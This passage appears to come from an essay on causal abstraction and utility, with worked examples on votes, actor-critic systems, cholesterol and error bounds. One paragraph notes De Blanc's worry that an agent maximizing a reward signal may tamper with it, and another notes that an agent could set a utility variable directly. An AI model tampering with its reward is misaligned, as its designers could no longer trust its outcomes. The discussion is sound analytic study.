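Her utility varies within each fiber, so no utility function over pass and fail reproduces it. A utility function over counts fails too, because 110 and 011 have the same count but she prefers the first by 4. If she could fix all three ballots, the result model would treat setting them to 110 and setting them to 011 as the same act, "set R to pass."

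How much an agent can lose by choosing interventions with the coarse model depends on how much utility varies among realizations of the same coarse state. Let δ be the largest difference in utility between two such realizations, and suppose each coarse state is assigned the midpoint between the utilities of its best and worst realizations. The assigned utility is then within δ/2 of the true utility of every realization, so the expected utility calculated in the coarse model is within δ/2 of the true value for every allowed intervention. The estimate may be up to δ/2 too high for the intervention that looks best and up to δ/2 too low for the one that is truly best. An agent who picks the intervention that looks best therefore loses at most δ in expected utility.

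For the relative, δ is 4, and she loses all of it if she settles for 011 when she could have had 110. But she loses nothing by using the result model when the only question is whether to run the advertisement. If each person votes in favor with probability p, independently of the others, voter 1 is on the winning side with probability 1 − p(1 − p), which is 0.76 both with the advertisement (p = 0.6) and without it (p = 0.4). Her extra concern therefore adds 3.04 to the expected utility of both options and doesn't change which is better.

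The party organizer from earlier values each vote at 1. A pass means two or three votes and a failure means none or one, so δ is 1 and the midpoints are 2.5 and 0.5. Using these midpoints, the result model gives an expected utility of 1.796 with the advertisement and 1.204 without it, while the true values are 1.8 and 1.2. The error is 0.004, well within the bound of 0.5. The bound is much larger because it has to cover any intervention that favors the best or worst realizations of a pass or a failure, and the advertisement changes their proportions only a little.

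Reinforcement learning, in which agents learn from rewards over many steps, has a similar theory. Abel's *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) includes ways of grouping similar states so that the best policy for the grouped problem loses only a bounded amount of value in the original one. When the predictions of causal models also match only approximately, a bound has to include the prediction error as well as δ.

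All of this assumes that the person knows the fine utility function. Usually they know only the coarse one and have never thought about most of the ways a coarse state can come about. The pullback then treats them as indifferent among those ways. They probably are indifferent among patterns of votes, but they may not be when a pass involves bribery. The mistake cannot be detected from the two causal models, because δ depends on preferences that the person has yet to form.

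### Why utility is a function and not a variable

The bicycle example showed why two agents' utilities for the same thing should not be separate variables in a causal graph. Jørgensen and colleagues describe the relation between a utility and the variables it depends on as constitutive, not causal. The collector's goal being satisfied consists in there being many bicycles, and is not a later event that the bicycles cause.

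In an example from Xia and Bareinboim's *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024), setting a coarse variable to 1 corresponds to setting two fine variables to "yes." These are two descriptions of the same act, so setting the fine variables does not cause the coarse variable to change afterward.

Treating utility as a variable would also allow an intervention that is useless to the campaign. Suppose the campaign's model had a variable U with the equation U = 10R − A. Someone could then set U to 10 and leave the proposal defeated, and an agent maximizing U would rank this above running the advertisement. If utility is a function of A and R, no such intervention exists. De Blanc's worry about agents that maximize a reward signal is related. A reward signal is a variable, a physical quantity that someone can tamper with, so it can stop matching the outcomes its designers care about.

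There are still good reasons to use utility variables, at least in experiments. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) include them in *Discovering Agents* to find out by intervention what a system is trying to achieve. They define agents, roughly, as systems that would change their behavior if their actions affected the world differently. In their smallest example, a mouse can go left or right but slips the wrong way a quarter of the time, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Suppose an experimenter lowers that probability to 0.1. If the mouse learns of the change and starts going left, that is evidence that it was after the cheese.

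Here the utility variable stands for an event, the mouse getting the cheese, and an experimenter can alter what leads to it. The approach is less suited to cases where the utility is only someone's evaluation of events already in the model. Kenton et al. also note that the labels depend on which variables the modeler includes. If the model leaves out a utility variable but contains its direct causes, their procedure labels those causes as utilities instead. Jørgensen et al. keep utility variables in one of their fine models to stay close to the example they take from *Discovering Agents*.

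### A goal that appears only in the coarse model

That example is an actor-critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and the actor chooses an action. The action affects the state of the environment, which affects the reward. In the one-step version, the actor's utility is the critic's prediction for the chosen action, and the critic's utility is −(reward − prediction)². The actor's goal is therefore a high prediction and the critic's is an accurate one, so neither has the reward as its goal.

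The system as a whole nevertheless seems to pursue reward. Kenton and colleagues report that Christiano raised a related puzzle with them in 2019. If we draw the system with the critic as the only agent, the standard graphical test for incentives implies that the system has no incentive to influence the state or the reward. Kenton and colleagues regard that diagram as a mistake, since the actor is an agent too. They also offer a coarser diagram with only an action, a state and a reward, in which a single agent maximizes reward. They call it accurate but do not prove that it is.

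Jørgensen and colleagues supply the proof. Suppose that there are two actions, 0 and 1, and two states, 0 and 1. Let s₀ and s₁ be the probabilities of reaching state 1 after each action, and let r₀ and r₁ be the probabilities of a reward in each state. The most accurate prediction for action a is

Q(a) = r₀(1 − sₐ) + r₁sₐ,

which is also the expected reward from that action. The actor picks the action with the higher prediction, so it picks the action with the higher expected reward, exactly as the single agent in the coarse model does. The abstraction map leaves action, state and reward as they are and drops the critic. The interventions here change how the variables respond to their causes, for example by altering s₀ and s₁, and the two models agree under all of them that have a coarse counterpart.

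With r₀ = 0.2, r₁ = 0.9, s₀ = 0.3 and s₁ = 0.6, the critic predicts 0.41 for action 0 and 0.62 for action 1, and the actor chooses action 1. If someone changes the environment so that s₀ is 0.8, the prediction for action 0 rises to 0.76 and the actor switches. The system behaves as if it wanted reward. But if someone freezes the critic at its old predictions before changing s₀, the actor sticks to action 1, although action 0 would bring more reward. The coarse model has no critic to freeze, so this case does not contradict the proof. It does limit the claim "the system wants reward" to systems whose critic can keep learning.

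Because the reward exists in both models, we can pull the coarse goal back to the fine model and use it to evaluate fine states. This utility function does not belong to any component of the fine model, though, and the pullback does not identify a part of the system that is trying to reach the good states. Someone who looked only for the components' goals would find an actor whose goal is high predictions and a critic whose goal is accurate ones, and would miss the goal that best predicts what the two do together.

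Whether a group has a goal of its own can also depend on how its members combine their preferences. Jørgensen and colleagues simulate five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country votes on how much to pollute. A citizen's utility rises with their own country's pollution up to a point and falls with the world's. The interventions lower the citizens' liking for pollution, as a tax or a campaign might. The coarse model replaces each country's citizens with one agent whose utility has the same mathematical form as a citizen's.

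Under one voting system, payments make it best for citizens to report their preferences honestly, and each country then chooses the level that maximizes the sum of its citizens' utilities. That sum has the same form as a single citizen's utility, so the coarse model is exact. A neural network trained to translate the interventions reduced prediction error by 95% compared with a baseline that ignored them. Under median voting, the reduction was 88.6%. When a randomly chosen citizen decided for each country, the coarse model did 9.3% worse than the baseline. The citizens had the same kinds of preferences in all three cases, but treating each country as having a goal helped only under the first two voting systems.

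### Values over several variables

Most people care about more than one thing, and it is useful to be able to consider the things one at a time. The campaign's utility, 10R − A, is a sum of a term for the result and a term for the advertisement. A constructive abstraction preserves this kind of separation. If each coarse variable wⱼ summarizes its own group of fine variables zⱼ, and the coarse utility is a sum of separate terms, the pullback is also a sum:

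U_L(v) = u₁(τ₁(z₁)) + … + uₙ(τₙ(zₙ)).

Each term depends on only one group, so someone who learns more about how ballots work can reconsider the term for the result without changing the term for the advertisement.

Utility usually does not separate into a sum over the fine variables within a group. The term 10R does not split into a value for each ballot, because the third person's vote in favor adds 10 if exactly one of the other two people votes in favor and nothing otherwise. Even when two variables contribute separately to utility, one can affect the other. The advertisement lowers utility by 1 and also changes the chance of gaining 10.

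If the coarse variables overlap, adding up their values can mislead. In Beckers and Halpern's grid of 10,000 pixels, the upper half and the left half share the upper left quarter. Suppose a designer values each black pixel in the upper half at 1 and each one in the left half at −1. If she considers the two variables separately, her ideal is 5,000 black pixels in the upper half and none in the left half, for a total of 5,000. No grid can have both, because filling the upper half also fills the shared quarter. For individual pixels, her utility is 1 for each black pixel in the upper right quarter, −1 for each one in the lower left, and 0 for each one in the upper left, where the two values cancel. Her maximum utility is therefore 2,500.

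Beckers and Halpern point out that the difficulty with interventions goes away if a single variable counts the black pixels in both halves together. The resulting model is a strong abstraction but useless to the designer. A count of 2,500 could mean that only the upper right quarter is black, which she values at 2,500, or that only the lower left quarter is, which she values at −2,500, so the spread within that one fiber is 5,000.

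She would do better with three separate counts, one for each quarter that the two halves cover. Each count has its own group of pixels, so the abstraction is constructive, and her utility is the upper right count minus the lower left count. This works because her values are proportional to the counts. If she wanted exactly 3,000 black pixels in the upper half, her utility would need a single term for both upper quarters, because the best count in one would depend on the count in the other.

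### A causal condition on how values combine

A person may not know whether two of their values are separable. Vassend proposes that the causal graph should often settle the matter. He begins with conditional value, the value that x adds when y already holds:

u(x | y) = u(x, y) − u(y).

Two variables are value independent if the value that one adds does not depend on the other. In that case u(x, y) = u(x) + u(y).

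Vassend's value Causal Markov Condition says that once we fix a variable's direct effects, the value it adds does not depend on any other variable, except possibly its causes. This reverses the ordinary Causal Markov Condition for probability, under which fixing a variable's direct causes makes everything except its effects irrelevant to its probability. He explains the reversal by saying that causes get part of their value from their effects, whereas probability passes from causes to effects.

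In his main example, a doctor considers an antibiotic that may relieve symptoms or cause an adverse reaction, and some patients have a risk factor for the reaction. The risk factor matters to the doctor's decision. But once we suppose that the patient will have the reaction, or that they won't, the risk factor makes no difference to how good it is to give the drug. If the risk factor turned out not to cause the reaction, and the rest of the graph were correct, the doctor should treat it as irrelevant to the value of the drug.

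The condition applies only to graphs that are value sufficient, meaning they contain every shared effect of any two of their variables. If the doctor's graph left out the adverse reaction, it would show no connection between the drug and the risk factor, yet the risk factor would still matter to the value of giving the drug. This would be a fault in the graph rather than in the doctor's preferences.

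On a value-sufficient graph, the condition is equivalent to a formula for total utility,

u(X₁, …, Xₙ) = Σ u(Xₖ | the direct effects of Xₖ),

which also holds for any smaller set that contains all the direct effects of its members. The medical example has eight variables. If each has two values, a person would need 256 numbers to give a utility to every combination, but only 42 to fill in the local terms. For a simple chain of states, and if the value a state adds doesn't depend on what follows, the formula reduces to the Bellman recursion of reinforcement learning, in which the value of a sequence is the reward for the current state plus the value of the rest.

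The formula also shows which values to revise when a finer model reveals a new shared effect. Suppose the campaign learns that if it runs the advertisement and the proposal passes, its opponents will go to court half the time, at a cost to the campaign of 8. The lawsuit is a shared effect of the advertisement and the result. Under Vassend's procedure, the campaign adds a term for the lawsuit and reconsiders the terms for its direct causes, which are the advertisement and the result. Everything else keeps its old value, including, say, the repair of the campaign's office roof, which has no part in the lawsuit. In this case the old terms can stand, and the new utility is 10R − A − 8C, where C is 1 if there is a lawsuit. The expected utility of running the advertisement falls from 5.48 to

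5.48 − 8 × 0.5 × 0.648 = 2.888,

which is less than the 3.52 from not running it, so the campaign should change its plan.

The old result model still predicts the advertisement and the votes accurately, because the lawsuit affects neither, and the preservation proof still holds for the old utility function. But the coarse state in which the advertisement runs and the proposal passes now has some realizations worth 9 and others worth 1. So a utility function can stop being constant on fibers when the model omits a shared effect that someone cares about. If the abstraction is constructive, the repair stays local in the fine model as well, because each local term pulls back to a function of one variable's group and the groups of its direct effects.

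### Whether values ought to obey it

Vassend presents his condition as a norm that rational decision-makers should often follow. The common view is that utility merely records what someone prefers, which implies that a person whose preferences link two causally unrelated things should have a utility function that links them too. The headache pill is a good case for Vassend because the person wants the pill only for its effects. His norm and the common view conflict over things that people value for their own sake.

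Consider someone who cares about equality between two strangers whose lives never affect each other or any third thing. She thinks that raising the second stranger's welfare matters more if the first is already well off, because the two would then be equal. Since the strangers have no shared effects, the condition requires her to value each one's welfare independently of the other's. Her preference violates it, though she has made no mistake about causes. Adding "inequality" to the graph as a shared effect would not help, because inequality is not an effect of the two levels of welfare but a fact about them that holds as soon as they do. It would also break Kenton and colleagues' rule that no value of one variable should logically exclude a value of another.

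Vassend limits the condition to variables that can stand in causal relations, so it doesn't apply to a belief such as "utilitarianism is true," which may affect how bad someone thinks lying is. This limit doesn't help with the strangers, because their levels of welfare are ordinary causal variables.

He also derives the condition from three assumptions. The first is that once we fix a variable's direct effects, its more distant effects do not change the value it adds. The second is that intervening on one variable does not change the utilities in unaffected parts of the graph. The third, which he takes from causal decision theory, is that the value of an intervention depends only on its effects and on whatever influences those effects. Someone who would take only the opaque box in Newcomb's problem may reject the third assumption. So may someone who thinks keeping a promise has value because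 she made it, since making the promise is not an effect of keeping it.

The promise-keeper could still satisfy the condition itself. Unlike the third assumption, it allows a variable's causes to affect its value, and her promise is a cause of her act. Vassend argues that the condition is even compatible with judging acts by their motives, though he leaves a full defense of this for elsewhere. He claims that the three assumptions are sufficient for the condition, not that they are necessary. But people who reject them need another reason to accept the condition, and the main one left is its agreement with intuition in cases like the antibiotic.

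Nobody can be sure that a graph contains every shared effect, and Vassend calls value sufficiency a tentative modeling assumption. When someone's preferences violate the condition, we can always suppose that they have in mind a shared effect that the graph omits. The medicine and the orange juice, for example, looked independent until someone discovered the side effect. It is therefore better to treat a violation as a reason to ask what the person thinks will happen than as evidence that their preferences are irrational.

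## Coarse variables that can be set in more than one way

The expected utility of an intervention is well defined only if the model gives each outcome one probability under that intervention. A variable that summarizes several finer ones may not meet this condition, because setting it to the same value in different ways can produce different results. The usual example is total cholesterol, the amount of cholesterol in a person's blood.

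### Two diets with the same total

Blood carries cholesterol mainly in two kinds of particle, low-density lipoprotein (LDL) and high-density lipoprotein (HDL). In the example, LDL causes heart disease, HDL prevents it, and total cholesterol is the sum of the two. A diet that raises LDL and a diet that raises HDL can therefore raise the total equally but have opposite effects on heart disease. Rubenstein and colleagues use this to explain why early experiments, which assigned patients to diets that changed their total cholesterol, disagreed about whether a higher total raised or lowered the risk of heart disease.

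Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* (2004), call a manipulation ambiguous when setting a variable to a value doesn't determine the values of the underlying variables that have the effects. They present the cholesterol case as a hypothetical example with made-up probabilities. Xia and Bareinboim, in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (2025), use a simpler version in which the risk of heart disease is 0.9 for someone with high LDL and low HDL and 0.1 for everyone else. If each kind of cholesterol counts as 0 when low and 1 when high, the risks are as follows.

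| HDL | LDL | Total | Risk in Spirtes and Scheines | Risk in Xia and Bareinboim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| high | low | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| low | high | 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| high | high | 2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

A coarse model that contains only the total and heart disease has to give one probability for "set the total to 1", so it cannot match both 0.9 and 0.1. The example violates what Xia and Bareinboim call the abstract invariance condition, which requires that if τ sends two fine states to the same coarse state, the fine equations produce the same coarse results from both in every context. The vote count meets this condition in the three-voter model, but not if the third voter has two ballots.

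Setting a coarse variable can have a determinate effect on one outcome and an ambiguous effect on another. In a second example from Spirtes and Scheines, the risk of heart disease is 0.1, 0.3 or 0.8 when total cholesterol is 0, 1 or 2 respectively, whatever combination of HDL and LDL produces that total. Setting total cholesterol therefore has a determinate effect on heart disease, but its effect on another disease that only HDL causes is still ambiguous.

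Suppose a doctor's goal is to lower a patient's total cholesterol from 2 to 1. With the first set of probabilities, lowering LDL reduces the patient's risk from 0.3 to 0.1, while lowering HDL raises it to 0.8. Both treatments fully achieve the goal, so the goal gives the doctor no reason to choose one over the other.

Someone can also lower their total cholesterol without reducing their risk of heart disease. In Xia and Bareinboim's model, LDL and HDL are independently high with probability 0.9 each under one diet and 0.1 each under another. Switching to the second diet cuts the average total from 1.8 to 0.2. But the dangerous combination, high LDL with low HDL, has probability 0.09 under both diets. The risk of heart disease is 0.9 with that combination and 0.1 without it, so the overall risk stays at 0.09 × 0.9 + 0.91 × 0.1 = 0.172.

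A randomized trial would not necessarily expose the problem. Spirtes and Scheines point out that a trial that lowers the total in one way measures the effect of lowering it that way, and its results would not show that another way might have the opposite effect. They think it is more honest to report the whole range of possible effects, assign probabilities to the underlying variables, or answer "can't tell."

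### What medicine now says about HDL

The example is right about LDL, but researchers no longer have good reason to think that raising HDL prevents heart disease. People with more HDL tend to have less heart disease. The background section of *The association of HDL-cholesterol levels with incident major adverse cardiovascular events*, a study of patients with type 2 diabetes, gives the difference as 2–3% for each unit of HDL. Drug companies therefore developed treatments to raise it. The review *HDL Function Versus Small Dense LDL* describes two large trials of niacin, a B vitamin. In AIM-HIGH (2011), niacin raised HDL from about 35 to 42 mg/dL in patients on statins but did not reduce cardiovascular events. HPS2-THRIVE (2014), with more than 25,000 patients, found no significant reduction either.

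Another class of drugs, the CETP inhibitors, raised HDL much more. One of them, anacetrapib, reduced cardiovascular risk modestly, but *Achieving More Optimal Lipid Control with Non-Statin Lipid Lowering Therapy* attributes the benefit to a fall in the other kinds of cholesterol. Genetic evidence is consistent with this. According to *Metabolic Memory in Cardiovascular Disease*, people born with gene variants that raise HDL did not have the lower risk of heart attack expected from the earlier correlations.

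On this evidence, total cholesterol is still ambiguous, since a rise in it may be harmful or make no difference. Doctors have largely dealt with this by setting goals for its parts. According to the American College of Cardiology's *Lower Sooner* (2026), the 2026 American guideline sets goals for LDL and for non-HDL cholesterol (the total minus HDL). For patients with a 10-year risk of 10% or more, the goals are LDL below 70 mg/dL and non-HDL below 100 mg/dL.

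The amount of HDL may be ambiguous as well. *Quo Vadis after AEGIS*, an article written after another failed trial, notes that HDL particles differ in size and in the proteins they carry, and that CETP inhibitors can increase some types that are associated with higher risk. Two drugs could therefore raise HDL by the same amount but have different effects.

### A fault in the causes and a fault in the values

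"Lower total cholesterol" can fail as a goal for either of two reasons, depending on what else is in the coarse model.

Suppose the coarse model contains the total and heart disease, and the patient cares only about heart disease. Her utility is constant on fibers because any two fine states with the same coarse description agree on heart disease. But she cannot calculate the expected utility of setting the total to 1, because the model has no single probability of heart disease under that intervention.

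Suppose instead that the model contains only her diet and her total cholesterol, and that she has adopted a low total as her goal. This model can predict the total perfectly, and the pullback preserves expected utility exactly. But the pullback also gives the same value to a total of 1 whether her risk of heart disease is 0.9 or 0.1. Here the fault is in her values, because she wanted a low total for the sake of her heart and would care about the difference in risk if she knew of it.

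Casini, Moneta and Capasso (2021), in *Variable Definition and Independent Components*, define an ill-defined variable relative to the other variables in the set. By their definition, total cholesterol is ill-defined in a set that also contains heart disease, but well-defined in a set whose only other variable is consumption of dairy products, which raise LDL. Spirtes, in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, notes that what counts as a manipulation of a variable also depends on which others are in the model. A drug that lowers LDL manipulates total cholesterol if the model leaves out LDL, but if the model includes LDL, the drug manipulates LDL and the total changes as a result.

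Each fault can occur without the other. If the losing side demands a recount whenever the proposal passes by a single vote, then "set R to pass" has no single effect on whether there is a recount, but a campaign that cares only about passing can ignore this. In the bribed vote, a pass has the same effects with or without the bribe, but the campaign may not value the two equally. The distinction matters because the faults are detected differently. Two trials that change the total by different means could reveal the causal fault. To find the other, somebody has to describe the realizations to the person whose goal it is and ask whether they value them equally.

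### Splitting the variable

The most direct remedy is to replace total cholesterol with LDL and HDL. This removes both faults if the parts have definite effects and the person can say how much she cares about each. However, it requires knowing that the parts exist and being able to measure them, and in Spirtes and Scheines's story the researchers know nothing about LDL and HDL.

Data on total cholesterol alone can also mislead researchers. Suppose HDL causes one disease, LDL causes another, and researchers record only the two diseases and the total. The diseases are independent of each other, but they become dependent once the total is known. If a patient's total is high and she doesn't have the disease that HDL causes, her LDL is probably high, so she is more likely to have the other disease. Casini and colleagues show that standard algorithms for finding causes in data would infer from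 this pattern that both diseases raise cholesterol.

They also give a test that can catch the mistake. If the total were a real effect of the diseases, it would usually have some random variation of its own. A sum varies only when its parts do, and here each part also affects one of the diseases. A variable is ill-defined when two independent variables both correlate with it, become dependent once it is known, and together account for every source of its variation. The test needs a statistical method that can separate the sources of variation, which is possible only under certain assumptions, such as that the variation is not normally distributed.

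Researchers who allow for hidden parts in a variable can draw fewer conclusions from the same data. Spirtes and Scheines consider a study that records total cholesterol, heart disease and the two other diseases, which gives twelve questions about whether manipulating one variable changes another. An algorithm that assumes unambiguous manipulations settles six of them, finding no effect each time. If it allows for ambiguity, it settles only two. Two of the four findings it gives up were false, because raising total cholesterol through HDL causes one of the two diseases and raising it through LDL causes the other. The other two findings were true, since heart disease causes neither disease.

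It can also be hard to know when to stop splitting variables. HDL may need to be split into particle types, and each of those might need to be split again. A model that splits every variable until no ambiguity is left may be as detailed as the fine model it was meant to replace.

### Restricting or specifying the interventions

Another remedy is to keep total cholesterol as a variable but restrict how people may change it. Rubenstein and colleagues handle ambiguity this way, by excluding the interventions that cause it. Suppose a doctor allows only treatments that lower LDL and leave HDL unchanged. With Spirtes and Scheines's probabilities, lowering the total by one step then reduces everyone's risk, from 0.3 to 0.1 for patients with high HDL and from 0.8 to 0.4 for patients with low HDL.

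This is still not enough for an exact transformation, because "set the total to 1" gives a risk of 0.1 for patients with high HDL and 0.8 for the rest. The coarse model becomes exact only if the allowed set contains a single way of reaching each total, or several ways with the same effect. It is then reliable only for people who keep to the allowed set. A new drug that lowers HDL would lower the total without being in that set, and an agent looking for the easiest way to lower the total might well choose the drug.

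A list of allowed interventions also can't show which ones are more likely. Rischel and Weichwald (2021), in *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, therefore ask the modeler for an intervention kernel. For each value of a coarse variable, the kernel gives a probability distribution over the fine interventions that bring it about. For total cholesterol, it might put all the probability on one diet or divide it among several with similar effects on LDL and HDL. For the temperature of a gas, it can give zero probability to heating the gas by making one molecule absurdly fast, and more to the ways heaters really work.

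Rischel and Weichwald use the kernel to measure how far the coarse model is from the fine one. For each coarse intervention, they compare the coarse model's prediction with the result of drawing a fine intervention from the kernel, applying it in the fine model and coarsening the outcome. The error, which ranges from 0 to 1, is the largest distance between the two distributions across all coarse interventions. They chose a distance for which the total error of successive maps is at most the sum of their individual errors.

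Rischel and Weichwald expect a large error when one coarse intervention stands for fine ones with very different effects. The error is large in some such cases, but it can also be zero. In Xia and Bareinboim's model, a total of 1 comes equally often from high LDL and from high HDL, so a coarse model fitted to observations gives it a risk of 0.5. If the kernel always raises LDL, the true risk is 0.9 and the distance is about 0.38. If the kernel raises LDL or HDL with equal probability, the true average risk is 0.5 and the error of the whole coarse model is zero, even though half the patients have a risk of 0.9 and half have a risk of 0.1.

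A kernel therefore gives the right expected utility for someone whose interventions occur in the proportions it specifies. A doctor who can choose which kind of cholesterol to change has no reason to use an average over the kinds.

### Averaging over the realizations

Often nobody knows how people will carry out a coarse intervention. Xia and Bareinboim propose a default, which is to treat the intervention as a random choice among its realizations, each with the probability it naturally has given the variable's causes. For a coarse value x_H, a realization x gets probability

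P(x | τ(x) = x_H, the causes of X).

They illustrate this with health insurance. Two plans both map to "cheap", but claims succeed with probability 0.9 under one and 0.1 under the other. One company sells the better plan four times as often as the worse one, and a second company does the reverse. "Choose a cheap plan" then gives a success rate of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 for the first company's customers and 0.26 for the second's.

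Xia and Bareinboim prove that a coarse model built this way agrees with the fine one on every question about coarse variables, including what would have happened otherwise. The causal graph becomes more complicated, though. In the fine model, the company affects a claim only through the plan, but the coarse model also needs an arrow directly from the company to the claim, because knowing the company helps to tell which cheap plan a customer has. In an experiment with images of colored digits, where the coarse variable recorded only whether an image was light or dark, a neural network without the extra arrow failed to learn the correct effect even with more data, while a network with the arrow kept improving.

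Weighting realizations by their natural proportions is one choice among several. One could instead take the worst or best realization, or weight them all equally. One could also give each person the realization they would have had anyway, but this is undefined for people who would have bought an expensive plan, and it requires information that is usually unobservable. Xia and Bareinboim argue that their default is closest to what someone studying "cheap plans" would mean. That is reasonable for describing a market, but someone about to buy a plan will get one plan rather than a mixture, and may be able to find out which it is.

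Averaging can also hide the best option. In Spirtes and Scheines's example, 20% of people have high HDL and 40% have high LDL, independently. So 32% of people have a total of 1 from LDL and 12% have it from HDL, which makes the average risk at that total

(0.32 × 0.8 + 0.12 × 0.1) / 0.44 = 0.61.

The risk is 0.4 for a total of 0 and 0.3 for a total of 2. A health official who used the averaged model to reduce heart disease would therefore try to give everyone a high total. The risk would then be 0.3, but it would be 0.1 with low LDL and high HDL.

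### Estimates made from aggregated variables

Researchers who estimate the effect of an aggregate from data also average over its realizations, often without knowing their proportions. In *Lost in Aggregation*, Tsao, Muandet and colleagues (2026) study this for instrumental variables, a common method for estimating effects without an experiment. An instrument changes the cause of interest and affects the outcome only through that cause. For example, economists have used people's quarter of birth as an instrument for years of schooling to estimate the effect of education on wages. But years of schooling are a total too, made up of different kinds of schooling that may affect wages differently.

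Suppose the aggregate is a weighted sum of parts, A = Σ αⱼAⱼ. Each unit of part j adds βⱼ to the outcome, and each unit of the instrument adds δⱼ to part j. The standard estimate then approaches

Σ βⱼδⱼ / Σ αⱼδⱼ

as the sample grows. The effect of an actual intervention that raises A by one unit is Σ βⱼdⱼ, where dⱼ is the amount by which the intervention changes part j, and Σ αⱼdⱼ = 1. Only the instrument's effects on the parts appear in the estimate, and only the intervention's appear in the true effect.

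In one of their simulations, A is the sum of two parts, and the instrument changes both equally. Each unit of the first part adds 1 to the outcome, and each unit of the second adds 2. With more data, the estimate approaches 1.5, whichever intervention a government has in mind. But raising A by one unit has an effect of 1 if only the first part changes, 2 if only the second changes, and 4 if the second rises by 3 while the first falls by 2.

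Tsao and colleagues identify two main conditions under which the estimate is right. The first is that every part has the same effect per unit of the aggregate. For education, this would mean that an extra year of kindergarten raises wages as much as an extra year of high school. The second, which they call highly contrived, is that the intervention changes the parts in the same proportions as the instrument did. When neither condition holds, the estimate can be arbitrarily far from the true effect.

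Researchers with several instruments often use the Sargan test to check whether they all give the same estimate. Disagreement would show that something is wrong, but agreement proves little, because two instruments that change the parts in the same proportions give the same estimate whatever effects the parts have. In simulations with 1,000 observations and two weak instruments, the test almost never detected the problem. Tsao and colleagues advise researchers to defend their assumptions about aggregation openly, to estimate the effects of the parts separately if possible, or to change the weights to match the effects. Changing the weights tailors the coarse variable to one outcome, and another outcome may need different weights.

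The result also affects what we can conclude from the evidence about HDL. If the amount of HDL is a total of different particles, studies that use gene variants as instruments show only that raising HDL in the way the variants do has no benefit. They can't rule out that raising one particular type of particle would help.

Aggregating only the outcome does not cause this problem. The party organizer who values each vote at 1 can estimate the advertisement's effect on the number of votes without knowing who cast them.

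## Approximate abstractions and the error they pass on to values

Few coarse models match the detailed ones exactly. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) takes its main example from climate science. Using wind speeds and sea surface temperatures at many points in the equatorial Pacific, Chalupka and colleagues had found a coarse model with one variable for wind and one for temperature. One value of the temperature variable corresponded to El Niño, the warm phase. The coarse model's predictions were informative but only roughly right, so someone who uses it to pursue a goal needs to know how much its errors could worsen the outcome.

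### Measuring the mismatch

Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern start from a distance d between coarse states, which the modeler chooses to suit the purpose. A researcher who has no interest in one variable can give it no weight. For each fine intervention i and fine context e, they compare the coarse state that the fine model leads to with the one that the coarse model predicts. The error is

min over κ, max over i, of Σ P(e) d(τ(L[i](e)), H[ω(i)](κ(e))), summing over all fine contexts e.

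The definition takes the worst case over the allowed interventions and a probability-weighted average over contexts. It takes the best case over the context maps κ that turn the fine distribution over contexts into the coarse one. If the models have no probabilities, it takes the worst case over contexts too.

Beckers and colleagues also give a version for people who don't control how a coarse intervention comes about. It averages the distance over the fine ways of carrying out each coarse intervention, weighted by how likely they are, and then takes the worst case over coarse interventions. Another version replaces the average distance with the probability that the distance reaches some threshold, for people who worry more about serious mistakes than small ones.

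Rischel and Weichwald kept the average over fine implementations, through their intervention kernel, but dropped the distance between states. Their error is a worst case over coarse interventions and uses the Jensen–Shannon distance between probability distributions. Suppose a fair coin flip determines which of two distributions an outcome is drawn from. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the average number of bits of information the outcome gives about the flip, and the distance is the square root of the divergence. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no outcome in common.

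The coin can also help test a model against reality. One player picks an intervention and tosses the coin to decide whether to carry it out or to draw a result from the model. The other player sees the result and states a probability that it is real. With a suitable scoring rule, the best possible expected score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model and the world.

### From prediction error to lost value

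Total variation is the distance most directly connected to expected utility. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions P and Q give to the same event, and it equals half the sum of |P(w) − Q(w)| over all states w.

Suppose that utility lies between 0 and 1 and that the fine utility function is the pullback of the coarse one. Let P be the fine model's distribution under an intervention i after coarsening, and let Q be the coarse model's distribution under the matching intervention. If the total variation between them is at most ε for every allowed intervention, then

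EU_L(i) − EU_H(ω(i)) = Σ [P(w) − Q(w)] U(w) ≤ ε.

The positive differences add up to at most ε, and U is at most 1, so they contribute at most ε to the sum. The negative differences can only lower the sum, because U is at least 0. Swapping P and Q gives the same bound in the other direction, so the two expected utilities differ by at most ε.

Now let a be the intervention that the coarse model ranks best and b the one that is truly best. Then

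EU_L(a) ≥ EU_H(ω(a)) − ε ≥ EU_H(ω(b)) − ε ≥ EU_L(b) − 2ε.

The middle step holds because a has at least as much expected utility as b in the coarse model. Choosing by the coarse model therefore lowers expected utility by at most 2ε. If utility spans a range of M instead of 1, the loss is at most 2εM. If utility also varies by up to δ among realizations of the same coarse state, the loss for utilities between 0 and 1 is at most 2ε + δ.

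The campaign's result model treats all three voters alike. Suppose the third voter ignores advertisements and is a firm supporter or a firm opponent with probability 0.5 each. With the advertisement, the first two voters both vote in favor with probability 0.36, and exactly one of them does with probability 0.48. The true chance of passing is therefore 0.36 + 0.5 × 0.48 = 0.6, but the model predicts 0.648. Without the advertisement, the true chance is 0.16 + 0.5 × 0.48 = 0.4, but the model predicts 0.352. The error is 0.048 in both cases, so ε is 0.048. The campaign knows what the advertisement costs, and a pass is worth 10, so its loss can be at most 2 × 0.048 × 10 = 0.96.

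| Cost of the advertisement | Coarse model: run / don't run | Truth: run / don't run | Loss from following the coarse model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.48 / 3.52 | 5.00 / 4.00 | 0 |
| 2.5 | 3.98 / 3.52 | 3.50 / 4.00 | 0.50 |
| 2.95 | 3.53 / 3.52 | 3.05 / 4.00 | 0.95 |

The last row comes close to the limit, so no smaller bound would hold in general. The same reasoning applies to Rischel and Weichwald's measure because, by Pinsker's inequality, total variation is at most about 1.18 times the Jensen–Shannon distance. An agent whose interventions follow the kernel therefore loses at most about 2.4 times the error by that measure.

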